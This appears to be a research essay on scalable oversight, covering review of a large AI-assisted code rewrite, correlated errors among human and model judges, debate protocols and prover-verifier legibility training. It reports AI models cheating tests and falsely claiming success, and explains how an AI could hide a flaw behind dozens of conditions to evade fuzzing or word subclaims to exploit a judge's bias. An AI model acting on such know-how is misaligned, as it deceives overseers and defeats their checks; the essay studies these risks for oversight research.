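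The average pull request still contained more than 6,000 lines. At 400 lines an hour, a brisk pace for careful review, reading everything would take 2,000 hours, enough to occupy more than three people full-time for the whole period. Sumner had rejected a gradual approach because it requires temporary code to connect the old and new parts. Reviewers would have to check that code too, so smaller steps reduce the width of each check but add to the total work.

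Both teams had a working program that already defined the right answer, which most overseers lack. Toub (2026) points out in *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* that a rewrite of this size was not affordable before AI agents. But checking a rewrite is easier than checking new software, because reviewers can compare each part with its predecessor. Reviewers of the social-science paper have no earlier version to compare it with and no set of a million tests to run.

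### Faults that cross module boundaries

Bun's new version fixed 128 bugs from the old one and introduced 19 known regressions, all since fixed. Some regressions show why comparing files in pairs was not enough. In one case, the translation set the size of a storage block to a placeholder of 64, while the original used up to 2,048. The original also had an off-by-one error that practically never occurred. The smaller blocks made it occur in real projects, and the program crashed because Rust checks for out-of-bounds accesses in released versions. To foresee the crash, a reviewer had to consider the placeholder, the old error and Rust's checks together.

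In another case, two lines looked the same in both languages, but Rust removes certain checks from released versions, along with any function calls inside them. One of those calls did necessary work. Test versions of the program kept the call and behaved correctly.

Evidence from older software suggests that most faults involve few conditions. In *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004) examined reported failures in medical devices, a web browser, a web server and a NASA database. One or two conditions were enough to trigger most of the failures, and none needed more than six.

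If that holds, thorough testing requires far fewer tests than there are configurations. A program with 100 on/off settings has about 10^30 possible configurations, but some set of 1,600 tests covers every combination of any six settings. For faults that need k conditions, the number of tests grows roughly like 2^k times the logarithm of the number of settings. Oversight needs this kind of slow growth as settings are added. The evidence is biased, though, because a fault that needs 15 conditions may never be triggered, and so never be recorded.

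Security and concurrency are harder to confine to one part of a program. Memory safety, for example, means that no part of a program uses memory it has already released or that belongs to something else. In Zig, a programmer may have to follow a piece of data through the whole program to be sure of this. Rust's compiler can check most code function by function, because each function declares how it uses its data. The exceptions are blocks marked "unsafe", where the programmer is responsible for memory safety. These blocks need special attention, and in the new Bun they contain about 27,000 of 780,000 lines, or about 3.5% of the program.

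Even so, an unsafe block can rely on guarantees from code elsewhere. In *FORGE Lab uses agentic tools to identify memory safety issues in Rust*, Bae (2026) reports that Microsoft's researchers found memory-safety bugs in Rust's standard libraries, some of which could be triggered by a program with no unsafe code of its own. Bae traces the bugs to patterns of misplaced trust. A reviewer who reads only the unsafe block would have to know which of its assumptions other code can break.

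Concurrency means that several parts of a program run at the same time. Two threads of 20 steps each can interleave in about 138 billion ways. If any step of one can affect any step of the other, the graph of their interactions has a treewidth of 20. For threads of 1,000 steps, the treewidth is 1,000, even if each thread alone stays within Thorup's limit of 6. Programmers reduce the treewidth by letting threads share data only at a few controlled points. One of the old Bun's crashes occurred when the thread that cleans up memory read a value that another thread was still changing. Safe Rust prevents this kind of error but not every mistake in timing.

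All these figures describe accidental faults. An AI system that wanted to hide a flaw could make it depend on more conditions than any tester combines. If the flaw appeared only when 40 independent on/off conditions had particular values, a random test would trigger it about once in a trillion tries. Since the rewrite, Sumner's team has run automatically generated inputs through Bun's parsers 100 billion times. If those inputs were random, the chance of triggering such a flaw at least once would be about 9%. The team's tool favours inputs that reach new code, so it does better than chance when conditions are checked one after another. It would lose that advantage if the flaw tested all 40 at once, because an input that met only some of them would not reach new code.

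## Conclusions that rest on fallible human judgement

People have to use judgement to evaluate a social-science study, a legal analysis or an assessment that an AI system is safe to deploy, because they cannot test these conclusions the way an engineer runs a program to see whether it crashes. A lawyer, for example, decides whether an old case is similar enough to serve as a precedent. The parameter for such work is the number of judgements on which the conclusion rests. How much this number matters depends on how often each judgement is wrong and how far the errors have common causes.

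AISI describes scalable oversight as reducing harder problems to easier ones that humans can judge reliably. Four AISI researchers, including Geoffrey Irving, who helped invent the debate method, doubt that existing methods can do this for some of the most important questions.

### Subtasks that still need judgement

*Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) considers a plan in which AI agents take over more and more of the research on making AI systems safe. Each generation of agents helps people estimate the probability that the next system is scheming, meaning that it covertly pursues a hidden objective. The paper argues that this estimate could be convincing but badly wrong even if none of the agents doing the research is scheming.

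Such research includes many tasks that lack clear criteria for success and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. Vague criteria alone would not be a problem. For example, people reliably recognize buses in pictures even though nobody can define exactly what makes a picture show a bus.

Breaking up a hard task that depends on human judgement tends to produce smaller tasks that also depend on it. Suppose researchers deliberately train a model to misbehave and then find a method that detects the misbehaviour. A safety assessment that cites this experiment depends on how relevant the experiment is to the next system. One could split that question by asking whether deliberate training produces the same sort of misbehaviour as ordinary training, and whether the method would still work on a more capable system. Experts could disagree about both parts, and a mistake about either could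 invalidate the assessment.

Some judgement almost certainly remains after decomposition, but there may be much less of it, because machines can check some of the parts, so people only have to answer the questions that need judgement.

The evidence that people judge such questions badly comes mainly from the history of science. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in a luminiferous aether, a medium that supposedly carried light waves. They gave it up only after the Michelson–Morley experiment of 1887 and Einstein's special relativity in 1905. A field can therefore share a mistake for decades, but this one concerned a broad theory, so it is weak evidence of how well people answer narrow questions.

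Physicists also corrected their mistake by experiment. Bowkis and colleagues reply that safety research cannot count on this, because people who trust an overly optimistic assessment may deploy a dangerous system before they discover the error. Joe Carlsmith is more hopeful in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025). He agrees that conceptual research is harder to evaluate than experiments, but expects automated experimental work to help by testing the methods that people use to evaluate everything else.

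Bowkis and colleagues also expect errors in AI-generated research to be harder to notice than human errors, because training rewards work that people approve of and so leaves the errors they miss. AI agents may also make mistakes that no human researcher would, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" and so revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. The failures measured so far are cruder. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that many such errors are still fairly easy to catch, so these rates are weak evidence that training produces errors nobody can see.

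### The arithmetic of a hundred judgements

The remaining premise is that errors are correlated. Suppose a conclusion depends on 100 judgements all being right, and each is right 99% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 100 are right is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For the 1,000 judgements in the million-step argument, it is about 1 in 23,000.

Several people could vote on each question. The table gives the chance that all 100 majority verdicts are right. A shared error is one that every judge makes on the same question.

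| Judges per question | All errors independent | A tenth of errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | 37% | 37% |
| 3 | 97% | 88% | 37% |
| 5 | 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 101 | nearly 100% | 90% | 37% |

If even a tenth of the errors are shared, going from five judges to 101 barely helps. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* makes the same distinction by modelling a person as a source of partly random answers. A protocol can filter out random noise by asking often enough, but systematic errors need some other remedy.

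Errors on different questions can also have a common cause, and whether this does harm depends on how the conclusion uses the answers. If all 100 judgements must be right, common causes help. In the extreme case, where a single cause spoils either every judgement or none, the chance that all are right is 99%.

Several pieces of evidence support a conclusion less strongly when they could all be wrong for the same reason. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next system is not scheming, but all assume the same theory of how AI models behave. If each paper had an independent 10% chance of being misleading, all ten would mislead only once in ten billion cases. But if every paper depends on the theory, and the theory has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that all ten mislead is at least 5%. An eleventh paper based on the same theory would not bring the chance below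 5%.

Dependence between errors in different papers can be hard to detect. If a third paper is wrong exactly when just one of the other two is wrong, the errors in any two of the papers can look independent even though the errors in all three are not.

The protocols for robust arguments do not protect against errors in human judgement, because they treat the judge's answers as the truth. If a conclusion rests on 67 of 100 studies and judges overlook the same flaw in all 67, random checks will confirm the conclusion.

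### How much judges' errors overlap

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the overlap for nine language models from seven developers. The models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, and the majority view of 100 people counted as the right answer. The average correlation between two models' errors, φ, was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

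effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)·φ)

For nine judges the result is about 2.2. The result cannot exceed 1/φ, or about 2.6, however large k becomes, so a thousand such models would be equivalent to fewer than three independent judges. The panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best member 71.8%. Independent judges with the same individual error patterns would have been right about 94% of the time. When all nine models agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, compared with an expected 99.99% for independent judges.

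These figures may exaggerate the problem somewhat, because Kohli deliberately included many sentences on which people disagree. Some of the "errors" are therefore minority readings of ambiguous text. But *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) reports a similar result, with ten model judges worth about 3.5 independent ones. The errors of two judges that differed only in the random seed used in training had correlations of 0.36 to 0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models.

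People's errors overlap less. By Kohli's measure, human annotators provided 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes, depending on the dataset. People also make partly different mistakes from models. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 safety questions, such as whether an agent's plan is dangerous. The correlation between the errors of a human panel and a model was 0.41, compared with 0.60 between two models.

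Panels of three raters were right 62.5% of the time and Claude Sonnet 65.3%. Someone who always knew which to believe would have been right 78.0% of the time, because the two make different errors. But the rules the researchers tried for choosing between people and models did slightly worse on average than using the better of the two alone. It is hard to tell from the answers and stated confidence who is wrong.

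Some human errors are systematic enough that majority voting would make them more likely. *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026) includes 196 written verdicts on debates in which one debater used an argument that exploits a cognitive bias. Judges sided with that debater 62% of the time, and no type of reasoning they gave for their verdicts protected them. If each judge independently had a 62% chance of siding with that debater, a majority of 25 judges would do so about nine times in ten.

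Discussion between judges does not reliably correct their errors either. When Carro and colleagues had panels of similar language models deliberate, initially correct minorities abandoned their answer more often than initially wrong minorities corrected theirs. The opposite happened in diverse panels.

All these measurements use questions with known answers. Nobody has an answer key for a new safety assessment, so overseers would have to estimate the overlap from other tasks. They cannot infer it from how often the judges agree, because good judges and judges who share a bias can agree equally often.

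### How misjudged rounds affect learning

When a model learns from verdicts, a few mistakes by the judge can cause many more by the model. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak et al., 2026) studies debaters who do not know what standard the judge applies. In each round they receive a question, propose an answer, exchange arguments and hear the verdict, but they never see the true answer. If the judge never errs, the best deterministic learner may have to give up to d wrong answers before it learns the standard. (This d is not the depth of a decomposition tree.) Lechner and colleagues prove that if the judge errs in k rounds, some learning problems force every learner to give on the order of k·d wrong answers.

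The proof uses one yes-or-no question, asked repeatedly. Exactly one of 4d possible arguments convinces the judge if the answer is yes, and none does if it is no. For d = 10 there are 40 arguments, and the debaters can try two per round, so they need 20 rounds to try them all. They alternate between answering yes and no during those rounds, so they are wrong ten times.

Now suppose the judge wrongly rejects the winning argument the first five times. One rejection no longer rules an argument out, so the debaters have to try all 40 repeatedly. They give on the order of 50 wrong answers, although the judge made only five mistakes.

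In ordinary online learning, where the learner sees the correct answer after each round, k false labels add only about k mistakes, plus smaller terms, so the learner's error rate approaches the rate of false labels over time. In learning from debate, the learner's error rate may never come close to the rate of false labels. Lechner and colleagues also prove that some cooperative strategy gives at most 16·k·d wrong answers on average.

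In another of their examples, the debaters choose arguments at random, and a judge who makes no mistakes reaches the right verdict three times in four. A learner who follows the majority of past verdicts will give fewer than nine wrong answers on average, however long the process runs. But if the judge misjudges a third of the rounds, always in favour of the wrong answer, verdicts are right only ¾ × ⅔ = ½ of the time, so they carry no information and the learner can only guess.

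These are worst cases, in which the mistakes fall where they do the most damage. If a judge rejected good arguments at random one time in ten, five wrong rejections in a row would happen once in 100,000 attempts. But a judge consistently prejudiced against one kind of argument would keep rejecting the same winning argument, much as in the proof.

### Checks that a person may carry out wrongly

A judge can also know what to check and still make a slip. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) gives a formal guarantee that accounts for such slips. Its running example is an AI-written conference schedule that supposedly has no conflicts. The organizer picks a requirement at random, asks the AI system for the relevant entries and compares them with the records. The organizer rejects the schedule if any check fails.

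The guarantee depends on three probabilities:

- q is the highest chance that a false claim passes a check carried out correctly. If one of 100 requirements is violated, q is 99%.
- c is the lowest chance that the person carries out a check correctly.
- a is the lowest chance that an honest AI system gives an adequate answer.

In the worst case, a bungled check always passes a false claim, so the chance of passing each round is at most 1 − c·(1 − q), which is 99.1% for c = 90%. It then takes 332 passed checks to bring the chance of accepting a bad schedule below 5%. Going through the whole list twice would take only 200 checks and, if mistakes were independent, would miss a single violation only 1% of the time.

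Mistakes can also cause true claims to be rejected. A schedule with no conflicts has at least an (a·c)^n chance of surviving n rounds. With a = 100%, c = 90% and 332 rounds, this minimum is less than one in a quadrillion. The real chance could be far higher, because the schedule may still pass a check that is done badly. But to guarantee that a good schedule is accepted 90% of the time, the organizer could make only about one mistake in 2,800 checks.

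Smaller checks can still be worthwhile. To verify the product of two matrices (tables of numbers), a person can multiply them directly or apply a short random test that exposes a wrong product at least half the time. In Zhang and colleagues' example, a person who multiplies directly accepts a wrong product up to 6.2% of the time, above their 5% target. Five random tests reduce this maximum to 3.3% and lead the person to accept a correct product at least 91% of the time. But these figures depend on assumptions about mental effort that nobody has tested on people. If direct multiplication is half as demanding as assumed, it meets the target too, and the person accepts correct products more often.

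The model requires every claim to be definitely true or false, and Zhang and colleagues explicitly exclude contested judgements. It therefore covers cases where an organizer misreads a time, but not cases where experts disagree about whether an experiment is relevant.

They also ran simulations in which one language model questioned another, without the formal checks. On difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct initial answers unchanged and 15% of its wrong ones. On the still harder Humanity's Last Exam, it accepted 25% of the correct answers and 32% of the wrong ones. Questioning helped only when the problems were not too hard for Haiku, the weaker model.

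### Whether the parts are easier to judge than the whole

Bowkis and colleagues grant that decomposition is useful as long as people can judge each part more accurately than the whole, and they call it an open question how often this holds in safety research. But if every part must be right, people need to judge each part much more accurately than the whole. For example, if people judge a whole task correctly 60% of the time and it splits into nine parts with independent errors, they must judge each part correctly about 94.5% of the time to do equally well. Each judgement can be less accurate when the evidence is redundant. If the majority of nine independent judgements decides, 60% accuracy on each gives the right verdict 73% of the time.

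*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026) tested decomposition on 191 questions where GPT-5-mini had low confidence. The model split each question into about nine subtasks and answered them. Online raters answered the subtasks where its confidence was low, and the model combined the results.

| Type of question | Change in accuracy, in percentage points |
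|---|---|
| Understanding long passages | +25 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | +18 |
| Finding facts | +10 |
| Detecting deception | 0 |
| Graduate-level science | −41.7 |

The samples were small, and the last figure is based on at most about 15 questions. The largest gain is also poor evidence about human judgement, because raters received only 0.5% of the subtasks for long passages. They received almost half of the subtasks for finding facts, so the ten-point gain there is more relevant.

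The model failed on deception. When a conversation was about gardening, it produced subtasks about gardening, and none involved checking whether the AI system in the conversation was behaving suspiciously. Each subtask may have been easy, but completing them all would not answer the original question.

Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by having the model explain how each subtask related to the original question. Human accuracy rose slightly, from 62.5% to 64.5%. But on questions the model got wrong on its own, accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8%, so people corrected fewer of the model's errors. They also recognized 84.9% of the dangerous plans, down from 89.7%. One likely reason is that the model had already filled in most of the answers. On one set of questions it supplied 96% of them, so people were mostly reviewing its judgements instead of making their own. The experiment is therefore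 better evidence about reliance on a model's suggestions than about whether small questions are easier.

Neither experiment used subject experts as judges, and Xu and colleagues note that experts might do much better, particularly on graduate-level science. *Confirmation bias* (2025) describes two studies in which people with structured assistance did no better overall than people who freely consulted a model. In the second study, experts found many of the AI-written research guidelines unhelpful. Bowkis and colleagues suggest giving non-experts tasks that experts can easily judge, so that the experts' verdicts show whether a decomposition method works.

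The case for decomposition is better when experts have to answer only within their own field. *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025) proposes a method for tasks beyond any single expert, in which experts rule out wrong answers instead of identifying the right one. For example, a cardiologist who cannot diagnose a patient may still be able to rule out heart disease. If each question has four options and experts rule out one of the three wrong ones at random, an AI system that answers wrongly will pick the excluded option a third of the time. So if its answers match the excluded option on 10% of the questions, about 30% of its answers are wrong. This method makes the experts' task easier, but the result is an average over many questions and does not show whether any particular diagnosis is correct.

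## Whether an AI can be required to keep its arguments simple

An AI system can usually defend an answer with any of several arguments. Suppose the question is whether a bridge can carry a 30-tonne lorry. The system could submit 10,000 load calculations, all of which must be right for the argument to hold. Or it could submit records of 40 crossings by heavier lorries, an argument that would fail only if every record were false. The judge doesn't need the calculations, even if they are all correct.

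Brown-Cohen and colleagues rely on this freedom in prover-estimator debate. They don't assume that every correct argument has low sensitivity (ρ). Alice only has to find one that does. The claim that one simple argument is enough has four premises:

- A simple argument for the answer exists.
- The AI system can find it and knows the answers to its subclaims.
- The argument is not too long.
- The judge, or the protocol, can tell that it is simple.

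*Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen and Irving, 2025) announced the protocol on the Alignment Forum, a website for AI safety research. A commenter, Thomas Kwa, asked which claims might lack a stable argument. Irving replied with a list much like the first three premises and explained why they must all hold at once. Mathematicians can extend the facts of a problem to a polynomial defined at vastly more points, so that one wrong fact makes most of its values wrong. A few random checks would then expose a lie. This gives a stable (low-sensitivity) argument for almost anything, but the debaters would not know the values they had to defend.

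### Existence and length

Some answers probably have no simple argument to support them. Barnes, citing Christiano, gave the example of a model that learns to translate between two languages from separate texts in each, without any example translations. Its choice of a word may depend on a faint pattern across millions of sentences, which no short list of evidence can capture.

Debaters may also fail to find an argument that exists. The honest debaters in Barnes's physics experiments understood physics and were trying to win, but Barnes thinks it plausible that they used the wrong tactics and could have built more stable arguments from independent lines of evidence.

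The length of an argument depends on who has to follow it. A strong chess program can recognize a lost position at once, while a person may need to see many lines of play. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* similarly distinguishes between the AI-judgeable form of a computation, in which the AI system can recognize each step as correct, and the human-judgeable form, which spells those steps out until a person can check each one.

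If the extended Church–Turing thesis is true, the AI system's work should always have a form that humans can judge. Under this widely held conjecture, a standard computer can imitate any computation with at most a polynomial slowdown. Human judgement and the AI system's work are both computations, so n steps of that work should have a human-judgeable form with at most some fixed power of n steps. But that power could be large, and the post's example is n^100.

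| AI-judgeable steps | Human-judgeable steps if n² | If n³ | If n^100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10^100 |
| 100 | 10,000 | 1 million | 10^200 |
| 1,000 | 1 million | 1 billion | 10^300 |

Nobody has measured the power for real AI systems, and 100 is a deliberately extreme example. Formal mathematics is a milder case, since formal proofs tend to be longer than ordinary ones by a roughly constant factor, often about four, although the factor is much larger in some subjects.

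The thesis also guarantees less than it seems to. A person can check any single multiplication inside a neural network, so the complete record of a model's arithmetic is already in human-judgeable form. For a model with 100 billion weights, that record contains roughly 200 billion operations per word. But checking it would only confirm that the model gave a particular answer. An argument that the answer is right needs steps about the subject, such as translation or medicine, and the thesis leaves the number of those steps open.

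Debate can avoid writing out an argument in full. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps, each of which expands into 1,000 simpler ones, and so on for k levels. The full text has 1,000^k steps, but a debate that follows one path needs only about 1,000·k. For k = 100, that is about 100,000 steps.

However, shortening the argument adds levels, and the number of debates needed to catch a lie grows like ρ^d, where d is the number of levels. With three levels of two-thirds majorities (ρ = 4), ρ^d is only 64, so cubic growth is manageable. With 100 levels and ρ = 2, it is about 10^30. Even ρ = 1.1 gives nearly 14,000, and an argument that stable would have to hold at every level even when 90 of its 100 supporting subclaims are wrong. So if the human-judgeable form is longer by a very large power, an argument can hardly be both short enough to debate and stable enough to check in a manageable number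 of debates.

### How a protocol rejects delicate arguments

A protocol can enforce simplicity through an explicit limit or through rewards. Li and colleagues' protocol limits ρ, and Alice loses if she exceeds the limit. Prover-estimator debate has no such test, but Alice's rewards have a similar effect.

Suppose the debate has the same stakes as in the drug example, with one point at the end. Alice truthfully claims that 100 requirements all hold. Bob gives her conclusion a probability of zero. He says exactly one requirement fails and each is equally likely to be the one, so he gives each a 99% chance of holding. His estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from the draws. She disputes his 99% for one requirement, the judge confirms that it holds, and she gains 0.01. She would have earned at least 1/16, about six times as much, with a stable argument for the same conclusion.

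For this reason, Brown-Cohen and colleagues expect training to steer Alice towards stable arguments. Brown-Cohen and Irving likewise pointed out that when designers choose how much the stakes grow from level to level, they also choose how stable Alice's arguments must be.

The protocol rejects correct but delicate arguments along with false ones. A long proof, for example, has ρ = 2 at every level of the halving tree, so any stricter limit rejects it, and a limit of 2 makes debate take more work than reading the whole proof. Li and colleagues' lower bound means that cleverer rules could not avoid this problem under the same assumptions.

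How much it matters depends on the kind of work:

- Formal proofs lose little, because a proof checker can accept them without any debate.
- Reports of faults lose almost nothing. When an AI system names the input that crashes a program, the judge can test that one input, and ρ is 1.
- Assurances that no fault exists lose the most. "No user can read another user's messages" is false if a single path through the code leaks them. The same is true of contracts, and of safety assessments in which every part must hold.

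Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider the rejection reasonable for human judgements, since people should distrust any argument that depends very precisely on many imprecise claims. Their reasoning is convincing when the claims are in fact imprecise. If a conclusion needs 100 judgements that are each 99% reliable, and their errors are independent, there is only a 37% chance that all of them are correct, so a judge who rejects the conclusion loses little. The reasoning is less convincing for a security audit, whose steps may each be very reliable but too informal for a proof checker.

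Alice can sometimes avoid rejection by claiming less. If she correctly claims that every citation in a report is accurate, ρ equals the number of citations. If she claims only that at least 99% are accurate, ρ stays at about 100 even for a million citations, because the claim is false only if more than 10,000 are wrong. The weaker claim would be good enough for most reports, but not for a proof, which needs every step to be valid.

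Alice can also change the work itself. Brown-Cohen and Irving describe a pull request that puts all the logic for a task into one giant function. It is probably full of bugs, but neither the author nor the reviewer can say where. A giant function that happened to work would look the same to the reviewer, and the protocol would reject it too. She would do better to write smaller functions with many overlapping tests. In this case, this takes more of her time, but the overseers get code that people can maintain.

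### When redundancy adds evidence

Overlapping tests are one form of redundancy, which seems an obvious way to make any argument less fragile. The announcement included a theorem that majority votes turn an argument into a stable one if every human judgement in it has enough independent supporting evidence. The construction goes back to John von Neumann's work on building reliable machines from unreliable parts.

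That theorem used the original, mistaken definition of stability. The corrected one allows errors to coincide in any way, which makes a large difference. In Brown-Cohen and Irving's example of a stable argument, 90% confidence in each subclaim justifies about 95% confidence in the conclusion. A conclusion that follows from a majority of three such subclaims is 97% certain if the subclaims are independent, but only 90% certain if all three fail together.

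Adding votes to a strict requirement makes ρ worse, for the same reason that it made the legal contract less robust. With 100 requirements that must all hold, taking five votes on each raises ρ from 100 to about 167. The extra judges still protect against individual judges' mistakes, but redundancy reduces ρ only if it replaces the strict requirement, as the records of 40 crossings replace the load calculations.

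ρ describes only the voting rule, not whether the redundancy is real evidence. A two-thirds majority of drug studies has ρ = 4 even if all the studies share a flaw, but the rule is sensible only if the studies could fail separately.

Suppose the judge starts at 50% on some claim, and a report that is right 90% of the time supports it. A second report that agrees can then add a lot or nothing:

| Second report | Judge's confidence after both |
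|---|---|
| Independent of the first | 98.8% |
| Copies the first half the time | 94% |
| Always copies the first | 90% |

A practical test is whether the second answer could have come out differently if the first was wrong. Rephrasing a question passes this test when the danger is a misleading word, but not when the judge holds a mistaken belief, because the belief will affect both answers. Asking more judges removes individual slips but leaves any mistakes they learned from the same textbooks. Bowkis and colleagues warn that AI-generated research may repeat itself more than human research, because the systems share weights, data and training.

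Independent lines of evidence offer the most protection. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* points out that when people are systematically wrong about a question, a protocol has to ask them different questions. For example, a judge might too readily accept a modelling assumption in the social-science paper. Alice could show that the result also appears in another dataset, under a method that doesn't need the assumption, rather than ask the judge again whether the assumption is reasonable.

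Confirming that evidence is independent is much harder for a judge than counting levels or computing ρ. Brown-Cohen and colleagues caution that no number of questions to the judge can establish independence, and that establishing it requires some causal knowledge. The fraction of errors that an argument must withstand is also hard to determine. In a comment on *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, Wei Dai asked how anyone could set this fraction by experiment, since many important questions have no known answers to compare people's judgements with.

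### Training models to give checkable answers

Researchers have also tried to train models to write answers that a weaker judge can check. The best-known experiment, *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (Kirchner, Chen et al., 2024), used grade-school mathematics problems and models from the GPT-4 family, which are weak by current standards.

In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024), OpenAI first trained a model only to get the right answer. Its solutions grew longer, used several methods for each problem and became largely unintelligible, although the answers were still correct. Contractors who had 45 seconds to judge each solution made nearly twice as many errors as they had on the model's earlier solutions.

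The researchers then trained a large model, the prover, against a much smaller one, the verifier, in repeated rounds:

1. The verifier learns to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones.
2. In a "helpful" role, the prover earns reward for correct solutions that the verifier finds convincing. In a "sneaky" role, it earns reward for convincing solutions that are wrong.
3. The new solutions, including the sneaky ones, go into the verifier's next round of training.

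By the end, people could judge the helpful solutions as well as they could before any of this training. But the prover was less accurate than one trained for correctness alone, a loss that researchers call the legibility tax. Its accuracy was about 60%, compared with 80%, so it kept only half of the improvement that came from training for correctness alone.

The gap in computing power between the two models also mattered. The method worked when the verifier had between about 1/1,000 and 1/60 of the prover's computing power. At 1/10,000, training became unstable and produced weak, illegible provers. When the verifier was as large as the prover, the solutions were accurate but hard to read. Kirchner and colleagues could not rule out poorly chosen settings as the cause. If the pattern is real, a judge can be too weak for this kind of training to help.

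They also suggested separating the model's reasoning from its proof. Kim and Lee (2026) tested a version of this idea in *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games*. One model solves the problem, and a second, the translator, rewrites the solution in a checkable form without changing the answer.

| Model | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Before training | 9.6% |
| Solver trained only for correctness | 57.0% |
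| Solver with translator | 56.9% |
| Single model trained to be correct and checkable | 22.3% |

The tax almost disappears, which suggests that much of it came from making one text serve two purposes. Kim and Lee caution that their single model could not reason before writing its proof, which may explain part of its low score. They used small, old models and did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. The translator has to preserve only the answer, so its explanation may have little to do with how the solver found it. That is acceptable for a proof, which can be checked without knowing how it was found, but it would not be for the social-science paper, where the judge also has to assess what the agent did.

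More capable reasoning models are not necessarily easier to follow. Roytburg, Sridhar and Ippolito (2026), in *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models*, collected 84,396 chains of reasoning from 12 open models on mathematics, science and logic questions. They showed two much weaker models the beginning of each chain and measured how often those models could finish the problem. The more accurate a model was, the less its reasoning tended to help, with a correlation of −0.39. GPT-OSS-120B, the most accurate model, ranked 11th of 12 for helpfulness.

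Kimi K2 Thinking was an exception, ranking third for accuracy and first for helpfulness. Its reasoning was long and repetitive, so its helpfulness came with greater length instead of lower accuracy. Roytburg and colleagues measured helpfulness only on problems that all the large models had solved, so the helpfulness rankings do not show how well weak models would catch mistakes. In a separate test, helpful reasoning was easier for weak models to verify in mathematics and logic, but the link was weaker for questions about facts.

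Another approach fixes the verifier in advance instead of training it. Zhang and colleagues describe Self-Proving Models, by Amit and colleagues (2025), in which a hand-written verifier checks each answer by sending the model queries. The verifier must reject wrong answers from every possible prover, so they fail even if training goes badly. The model only has to pass its checks on typical questions. However, nobody can yet write such a verifier for a research paper.

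These experiments support the premise that an AI system can find a checkable form for its arguments, at least for short answers. A solution to a school problem has few enough steps for a judge to read them all, so the experiments do not test whether a model can find a low-sensitivity argument for a claim that would otherwise take a million steps to support.

### The dispute over prover-estimator debate

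Barnes, who first described obfuscated arguments with Christiano, responded to the announcement of prover-estimator debate in June 2025. She was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should substantially change people's views on whether such arguments are a problem for methods that split up questions. She also found the paper's title, which refers to "avoiding" obfuscation, a bit misleading.

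She sees two reasons for hope. Obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice, either because they are hard to construct or because honest debaters usually have a compact, stable argument available. Or a protocol might distinguish arguments by what the debaters know. The proof behind a primality test fails if any lemma is false, but mathematicians have concepts that would quickly lead them to the false lemma. Nobody has such concepts for the intervals in the factoring example. A protocol that recognized this difference could accept the proof and reject the argument based on intervals. Prover-estimator debate cannot distinguish them this way, because both arguments have high sensitivity.

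Jacob Pfau asked why Barnes was not more persuaded. He suggested that she might already have known that obfuscation threatens only completeness, or might have thought Bob's strategy too demanding to matter. Barnes replied that she had always seen it as a completeness problem. She said that anyone can get soundness by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated, and that the difficulty is accepting the honest ones that look similar. She did not think the protocol solved the examples in the original post.

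Brown-Cohen and Irving had already written that they did not resolve whether most questions have stable arguments, and Irving agreed with Barnes's first comment. The disagreement is therefore mostly about how much the result is worth. The protocol accepts stable arguments whose subclaims Bob cannot settle, so it does more than ignore suspicious arguments, but it does not help with delicate ones.

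One of Barnes's objections is now weaker. She understood stability to mean that a conclusion must be more certain than its least certain subclaim, which excludes any argument whose errors add up. The corrected definition allows errors to grow by a factor of ρ per level, so a conclusion that depends on two or three claims now qualifies with a moderate ρ, though a long proof still does not.

Another commenter, Gurkenglas, asked what happens in the protocol if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving answered that the two have to be similar models and Bob should be able to see Alice's reasoning or her context. If Alice is much stronger, or a very different model, she could make arguments that Bob cannot defend against.

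Charlie Steiner asked about judges with a systematic bias, such as a tendency to believe claims that sound positive. Alice writes the subclaims, so she could word them to make the judge's answers inconsistent. Bob would then lose whether he agreed with the judge or kept his own estimates consistent. Irving agreed that this is a big issue. He described debate as a faster way to carry out an enormous evaluation by people, so the speed will not help if people's bias makes the full evaluation unsafe. He was particularly worried about automated safety research, because people love to be optimistic about new safety schemes.

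Barnes and Irving agreed that better experiments are needed. Irving said that most studies since Barnes's had been too weak to detect obfuscation. Barnes wanted experiments to use well-trained judges who engage deeply with each question, and to aim for very high reliability rather than a statistically significant gain over a baseline.

Pfau suggested a way to find out how often stable arguments exist. The debaters see a textbook's proof of a theorem and argue about whether the proof uses another particular theorem, while the judge does not see the proof. A dishonest debater can present a different, equally valid proof, so the honest one has to argue about which proof is more natural. Pfau chose the task because it resembles giving research advice, and he was unsure what independent evidence would look like there.
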